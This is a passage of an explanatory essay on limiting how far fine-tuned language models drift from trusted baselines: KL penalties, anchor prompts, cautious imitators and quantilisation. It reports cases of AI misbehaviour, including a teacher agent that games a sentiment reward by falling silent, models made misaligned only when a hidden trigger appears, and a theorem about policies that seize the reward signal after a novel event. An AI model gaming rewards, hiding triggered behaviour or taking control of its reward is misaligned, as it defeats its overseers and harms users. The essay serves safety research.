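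There are reasons not to rely on this result. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers chose the penalty's strength partly by measuring misalignment on general questions, so they already knew what kind of failure to look for. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 5.8% of answers to general questions were still misaligned after training on legal advice with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment general again.

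The KL penalty hurt performance more on tasks that were further from the baseline's usual behavior. In a test of arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but models trained with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%, as before training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty weight (β) of 0.1. With β at 1, it fell to 61%.

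Mixing in general data avoided most of these drawbacks. The model still learned the swapped symbols, and it learned the narrow behaviour about as well as with no defence. However, 11% to 15% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or fewer under the KL penalty and 11% to 23% with no defence. For the larger model, the KL penalty prevented more misalignment than the mixed data on three of the four datasets.

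### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report results that may explain the KL penalty's success. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings. Some runs trained the model to imitate given answers, and others used reinforcement learning with no explicit KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than imitation for the same improvement on the new task.

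The KL divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting. In the language models, a curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, which the researchers could train to completion, it explained 96%, and the same curve fitted both kinds of training. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

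The small network also allowed a more direct test. It had to label a digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so there were many perfect solutions. The researchers worked out which of these was closest to the original model in KL divergence. Training the network to imitate that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They say reinforcement learning has an advantage because it learns from responses that the current model already produces, so it tends to find a nearby solution.

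The researchers don't know why this relationship holds, and later experiments have given mixed results. If it held everywhere, developers could protect prompts that never appear in training by limiting divergence on those that do, which would be a strong argument for an ordinary KL penalty.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned general-knowledge questions by imitation, its accuracy on other tasks, including safety tests, fell by 38.5 percentage points, whereas it didn't fall with reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to training on the model's own current responses, and they found that divergence from the starting model didn't always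 track forgetting.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that learning from the current policy's own samples barely changes old behaviour that is well separated from the new. But emergent misalignment suggests that behaviours that look unrelated aren't always separate inside a network.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the correlation between divergence on the training data and forgetting in models that learned from news articles and biomedical documents. The correlation ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, but each value came from only six models. With six points, even a correlation of 0.8 could be chance, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the relationship. The results for the KL penalty are more informative. After training on the news articles, one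 3-billion-parameter model's score on hard mathematics fell from 37% to 24% without the penalty, but only to 36% with it. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it.

Luo and colleagues trained models that read images on five tasks in sequence. In their 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO's accuracy averaged 59.3% just after each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty reduced forgetting in this model, but not consistently across the three sizes they tested.

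Their own method, CPO, approximates a penalty on the earlier tasks without needing their prompts. It finds the parameters that changed most while the model learned those tasks and discourages further changes to them. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 67.3% with CPO, compared with 70.1% to 55.9% with the best rival method. Protecting the same number of random parameters had almost no benefit.

Low divergence on the training task is therefore a useful sign but not a guarantee. Even the 71% figure concerns average scores on broad benchmarks, and those averages could stay the same while answers to drug questions got worse.

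### Which prompts should anchor the model?

A more direct approach is to penalise divergence on prompts outside the task. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty on other text almost eliminated the drop. The penalty worked as well on text the model had written itself as on documents from another model's training data.

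Representative text was hard to get. Marek and colleagues point out that models tuned for conversation may not be able to write realistic user prompts, and that it isn't clear how to collect prompts covering everything a model has learned. They gave the model only the marker that begins a document and let it continue. It produced text like its pretraining data, including the start of a report on a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and some Python code.

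Such text is probably a good anchor for general knowledge, which is what they tested, but it may be a poor one for how a model treats its users. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* found that later fine-tuning generally did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98 in four models. Referring a user to a pharmacist is likely to be a habit of this kind, and using a history of Cinderella as an anchor does little to protect it.

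This suggests choosing anchors from conversations where the post-trained model answers very differently from the pretrained one. Developers have both models and can compare them without ratings. Kaczér and colleagues choose conversations in a similar way, by comparing an aligned model with misaligned ones. Zhang, Weckauff and their co-authors used a model's activations on each evaluation question before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. This might help developers find vulnerable prompts in advance.

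To check whether the anchors are sufficient, a developer has to test prompts that weren't anchors. Measuring divergence doesn't require ratings, so the developer can compare the old and new models on a very large number of real user prompts and read the answers that changed most. The developer should reserve whole categories of prompts for this test, because a model might stay close to the baseline only on prompts similar to the anchors.

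No sample can rule out a change on very rare prompts. If 3,000 random prompts reveal no harmful change, the developer can be 95% confident that such changes affect fewer than one prompt in 1,000. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The models were misaligned on other questions only when the trigger was present, so tests without it would have missed the problem, however many prompts they included.

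### When the change should spread

Anchoring can block improvements that developers want to generalise, a drawback that the experiments on bad behaviour don't measure. Developers often want training to generalise because they can't collect comparisons for every prompt. If a model learns from conversations about history to admit when it isn't sure, it should do the same when someone asks about drugs. Holding it to the baseline on drug questions would prevent that improvement.

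Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that abilities can spread in this way. After their 4-billion-parameter model learned the five tasks with CPO, its average score on 11 other benchmarks rose from 59.5 to 64.3. Its score rose from 57 to 74 on one mathematics benchmark but fell from 68 to 49 on questions about everyday photographs, a large loss that isn't visible in the average. These benchmarks also measure ability, and good conduct may spread differently.

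How fine-tuning generalises can depend on the context of the trained behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that models didn't become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A developer could have equally many examples with and without that context, so the number of examples can't distinguish the two cases.

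By the standard of safe policy improvement, an improvement that spreads to drug questions is still a departure without evidence. Shared parameters can spread malice as well as honesty, so a change isn't trustworthy just because it generalises. But the developer could train one version of the model with drug questions as anchors and another without them, then collect the missing evidence by having pharmacists rate both versions' answers to the same questions. If the version without anchors did better by more than the margin of error, the developer would remove them.

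## What if the baseline cannot be trusted where it matters?

A relative guarantee protects users only from answers worse than the baseline's. In the earlier example, the baseline made false claims in 2% of its answers to the question about combining two uncommon drugs. A new model that makes false claims just as often meets every such guarantee. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on what the baseline does in the situations that matter most.

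### What each baseline can be trusted not to do

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses "trusted" in a narrow sense. A trusted policy is assumed to avoid the particular bad outcomes a developer is worried about, but not to be good in every way. By that standard, a clumsy baseline can be more trustworthy than a very capable one. The table applies this standard to four candidate baselines. Its entries are judgements based on where each baseline comes from, not experimental results.

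| Baseline | What a developer can reasonably trust it not to do | Where that trust is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Exploit a reward model, since it has never trained against one | False or harmful text, which its training data contain |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | Things its demonstrators clearly avoided on familiar prompts | Prompts unlike the demonstrations |
| Previous release | Make common, obvious mistakes, since users would have complained | Rare prompts, and faults that users enjoy, such as flattery |
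| Human experts | Things their training and conscience rule out | Questions beyond their knowledge |

Using each release as the baseline for the next also allows changes to compound. If every release may make a response at most twice as likely as the one before, ten releases can make it 1,024 times as likely. Also comparing each release with one fixed baseline would reveal the drift.

A developer can also penalise divergence from several baselines at once, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) does. Averaging the KL divergences from two baselines is equivalent, up to a constant, to using a single baseline proportional to the geometric mean of their probabilities. Suppose the previous release answers the drug question outright 10% of the time and a more cautious supervised model does so 0.1% of the time. The combined baseline answers outright about 1% of the time,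 whereas averaging the probabilities would give 5%. Combining baselines helps only if at least one of them already avoids the mistake.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a policy with a finite KL penalty cannot produce a response to which the baseline gives zero probability. But language models give every token some probability, so none of the first three baselines rules out any response. A human expert might rule some out, but nobody can compute an expert's probabilities. The developer has to train a model to imitate the expert, which is roughly what supervised fine-tuning does.

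### Staying close to an imitation

The imitation can differ from the expert in a way that a KL penalty doesn't detect. Suppose a pharmacist would never answer the drug question outright. An imitator can't be certain of that from a limited record. Laplace's rule, a simple Bayesian estimate for two possible outcomes, assigns a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) to an outcome that has never occurred in *n* observations. After 98 referrals and no outright answers, an imitator using this rule would answer outright 1% of the time.

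The pharmacist's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01, so by the usual measure the imitation is excellent. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the pharmacist, because it sometimes does what the pharmacist never does. Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so two towns that are each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and his co-authors point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy it. The pharmacist and the new policy can both have arbitrarily small divergence from the imitator, even when the new policy's divergence from the pharmacist is infinite.

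A reward-seeking policy would do more than copy the imitator. A policy that always answered outright would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, from this imitator. More data raises the divergence very slowly, to only 13.8 after a million referrals. Even that assumes the imitator treats all those prompts as relevant, and it has no such record for a new kind of prompt.

### Little constraint in new situations

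Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about an idealised imitator. The imitator considers every program that could describe how the person acts, and initially gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. This procedure, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

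Write *K* for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Let *U* be a reward function with values between 0 and 1, let *E* be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let *v* be any value below the highest expected reward still achievable. The theorem says that some policy π expects to earn more than *v* from then on, and that its divergence from the imitator π_b satisfies

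$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2\qquad\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,p)+d$$

Here *p* is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to everything that had happened so far, and *d* is a small constant. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, so its printed bound is looser than its proof allows.) In words, if the reward and the new event are both simple to describe, a policy can pursue the reward almost perfectly while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safe the person is.

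The proof rests on a simple construction:

1. Take any program that might describe the person.
2. Write a second version that behaves identically until *E* happens and then pursues the reward. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Before *E*, the two versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
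4. When *E* happens, versions like the second therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that fraction of the probability it has under the reward-seeking policy, which limits the divergence to Δ bits, or Δ ln 2 in the natural-log units used so far.

Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code. The limit is then 693 nats, which must cover all the agent's future actions. A harmless change of style averaging 0.01 nats per token would use up that limit in about 140 answers of 500 tokens each.

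The length of the training record doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and his co-authors prove that this effect is very weak, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that some very large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions, so there is always a future moment with a short description. The policy can imitate the person until then without penalty. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem in practice, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

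Unlike the earlier result about heavy-tailed rewards, this one holds for bounded rewards, since *U* never exceeds 1. It shows that a policy with high reward and a small divergence exists, but not that training would find it. That policy is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be if the surest way to earn it were to take control of the reward signal. The theorem also treats the agent's life as one long episode, which fits an agent that works for months better than a chatbot that starts afresh with each user.

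Changing the measure of distance from the baseline doesn't obviously help. Under a limit on total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the person. A limit on KL divergence is safer because whatever is impossible under the baseline stays impossible.

### A teacher that stopped talking

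Cohen and his co-authors tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the teacher's baseline. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

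They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it didn't work. Once the agent found a good strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a network that enforces a total KL budget for each conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

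When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so a silent conversation quickly collects half-points until the tokens run out. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicts more silence, and continuing adds almost none. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and fitted in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't switch spacing or make silence certain, but it used nearly all 10 moving in that direction.

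GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher that had moved less from the baseline.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Untuned Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

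The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. A commenter on a forum post about the paper suggested another check, so far untested, of whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal, since a silent lesson would look strange in summary even when each token is likely.

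The result fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for its main claim. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the baseline does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. If the baseline had been a perfect copy of human teachers, 10 nats would still have allowed anything those teachers do that often. Cohen and his co-authors argue that far fewer real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the agent must be further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but it is a guess rather than a count from the training data. The silent policy was also simple for reasons unrelated to earning the most reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies are simple, and it didn't involve an unprecedented event. The researchers say that the models and training methods of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

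### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

The proposed remedy keeps the KL constraint but changes the baseline. The new baseline uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person being imitated gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

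The method ranks the models by their current weight and adds up the weights from the top to decide which models are plausible. A model stays in if its own weight is at least a fraction α of the running total. Suppose there are four models of how the pharmacist handles the drug question, and α is 0.05.

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of the running total | Refers | Answers outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
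| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 95% | 5% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 80% | 20% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% | 90% |

With Model D excluded, the lowest probability that any remaining model gives to a referral is 80%, and the lowest for an outright answer is zero. The cautious imitator therefore refers the user 80% of the time, never answers outright, and asks the pharmacist the other 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average all four models and answer outright 4.2% of the time. With that imitator as the baseline, a reward-seeking policy could raise the rate to 100% with a budget of 3.2 nats. With the cautious imitator as the baseline, no finite budget would let the policy answer outright.

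The guarantee follows in one step. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller number makes every ratio in the KL divergence larger, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{cautious}})\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{person}})$$

Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Cohen et al. describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

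### The cost in human attention

The 2022 paper proves that requests for help become rarer over time. If *q*ₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, *A* is the number of actions and *w* is the starting weight of the true model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the probability can't stay above any fixed level forever, although the requests may never stop. The bound is too large to be useful as a number. In the paper's example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, there are about half a million possible models of the agent's taste, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the right-hand side is about 10⁵⁰, while the sum over the 32,768 steps of the simulation can't exceed 32,768.

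In practice the imitator did far better. It asked for help about 487 times per run, averaged over 20 runs. That is about 4% of the decisions, counting only the three steps in eight when a client needed a restaurant. No client quit, though they would have if the recommendations had clearly not matched their tastes.

Long text would be harder. Suppose the plausible models agree so well that the lowest probabilities they assign to each possible next token add up to 0.99 at every step. The imitator would still finish fewer than 1% of 500-token answers without asking a human for help. A policy that never asked would have a divergence of at least 5 nats from the imitator on every such answer. The developer must therefore either have people answer the requests or allow a larger KL budget. Even if requests were rare, a chatbot that answered a billion prompts a day and asked about one in a thousand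 would need a million human replies a day.

Nobody can run the full version, because the weights are impossible to compute when the set contains every possible program. Limiting the set to programs that run quickly makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are still far too many programs to check. Cohen and colleagues also name two weaknesses in the assumptions. The true model has to be in the set, which is unrealistic when the imitator is copying a person, and setting α requires an estimate of that model's starting weight.

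In 2024 the researchers called a practical approximation of the cautious imitator an open question. A small ensemble of imitators is the obvious candidate, but the researchers were reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there was a strong argument that the ensemble covered every relevant possibility. PEPO applies a similar lowest-probability rule to policies trained on preference data, but it rescales the resulting probabilities, so it answers even when the cautious imitator would ask for help.

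### Limiting how much worse than the baseline things can get

Quantilisation limits how much optimisation can multiply the harm that the baseline will sometimes do. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser as ranking the baseline's actions by expected reward and picking at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the baseline would do, choosing each action in proportion to how often the baseline would take it.

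Its safety bound takes two lines to prove. Discarding everything outside the top fraction and rescaling multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_b(a)\,c(a)$$

The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. If the baseline makes false claims in 2% of its answers, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 makes them in at most 20%. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee earns a higher expected reward.

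This is a limit on likelihood ratios, like the cap in conformal policy control, and it restricts rare disasters much more tightly than a KL limit does. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from its baseline. If the baseline produces a particular response once in a million times, the quantiliser can produce it at most once in 100,000 times, while another policy with the same KL divergence could produce it about 20% of the time. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both kinds of limit in one family of divergences, in which order 1 gives the usual optimum under a KL penalty and infinite order gives a quantiliser.

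The bound is relative to the distribution the developer actually samples from. Suppose a pharmacist would never answer outright, but an imitation of the pharmacist does so 1% of the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 that samples from the imitation may then answer outright 10% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, asks where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

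MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly when they act repeatedly. Choosing from the better half of a model's whole responses at most doubles the expected harm, but choosing this way for each token could double it every time.

### How much to select

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when the method has the best guarantee. True performance is the measured reward minus a hidden harm that averages *k* under the baseline. If this harm is never negative, a quantiliser's average true performance is at least its average measured reward minus *k*/*q*.

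Suppose the baseline's measured rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *k* is 0.02. Copying the baseline guarantees 0.48. Choosing from the top fifth guarantees 0.80, the best result here. Choosing from the top fiftieth guarantees slightly less than zero. The best fraction is √(2*k*), which grows with the baseline's hidden harm. At *k* = 0.5 this fraction reaches 1, so the developer should copy the baseline.

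The guarantee fails if the benefits that the reward misses can also be arbitrarily large. An action that looks ordinary might then be very good, and a quantiliser that drops it would lose more than the bound allows. In that case only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that even under the favourable assumption, imitation is better unless some fairly common actions clearly outperform the average.

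Small experiments support quantilisation over full optimisation, but its advantage over imitation is less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a grid with one square that displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth nothing, and others that were really worth 0.9. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent stayed on the false square. A quantilising agent earned a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. Carey compared the methods on a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a misleading reward. Quantilisers beat full optimisation on all three. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

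For language models, the simplest version draws many responses from the baseline and picks one that ranks near the top. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little relative to its drawbacks. Drawing a hundred responses allows only a one-in-a-hundred selection, and making the result more capable also makes it less like the text the developer trusted. A reply to the post argues that this trade-off matters less than the chance that the training text wasn't safe to begin with.

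### When the baseline is the problem

Carey's formula implies that the more hidden harm the baseline does, the closer the developer should stay to it, because any selection might multiply that harm. Staying close gives the best guarantee available for a bad baseline, but it leaves the harm in place. SPIBB has the same weakness when its baseline is poor.

Suppose the baseline recommends an outdated dose of some drug in 30% of its answers, and the preference data contain only three comparisons about it. SPIBB would preserve that 30% exactly, and the result would still qualify as safe. If 10,000 people ask, about 3,000 get the wrong dose. The hospital in the first section was right to keep the ninety-year-old on the old schedule because that schedule had a track record, without which keeping it would also have been risky.

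A KL penalty handles this case better than SPIBB does. Eliminating the outdated dose and rescaling the other answers gives a divergence of only 0.36, whereas raising a response from 0.1% to 30% gives 1.46. The penalty is usually smaller for removing a bad response than for making a rare one common. But it doesn't identify which responses are bad. If the reward model gives the outdated dose a higher score, perhaps because old textbooks repeat it, training will make the mistake more common.

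Holding a model to a baseline can also lower the ordinary quality of its output, as it seems to have done in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation test. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss for their own remedy, which they expect to reach "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. For example, a model restricted to what a pharmacist might say can't warn about an interaction that no pharmacist knows.

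Part of the problem in the dosing example is that the rule counts only comparisons as evidence. A current medical guideline is strong evidence that the old dose is wrong, even if annotators never compared two answers about it. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer could correct the baseline through supervised fine-tuning on new answers that pharmacists write from the guideline. The same constraint would then protect the corrected dose. This works only for faults that someone has already recognised. To find others, the developer has to test the baseline against outside standards, because comparing each new model with the baseline will never reveal a fault they share.
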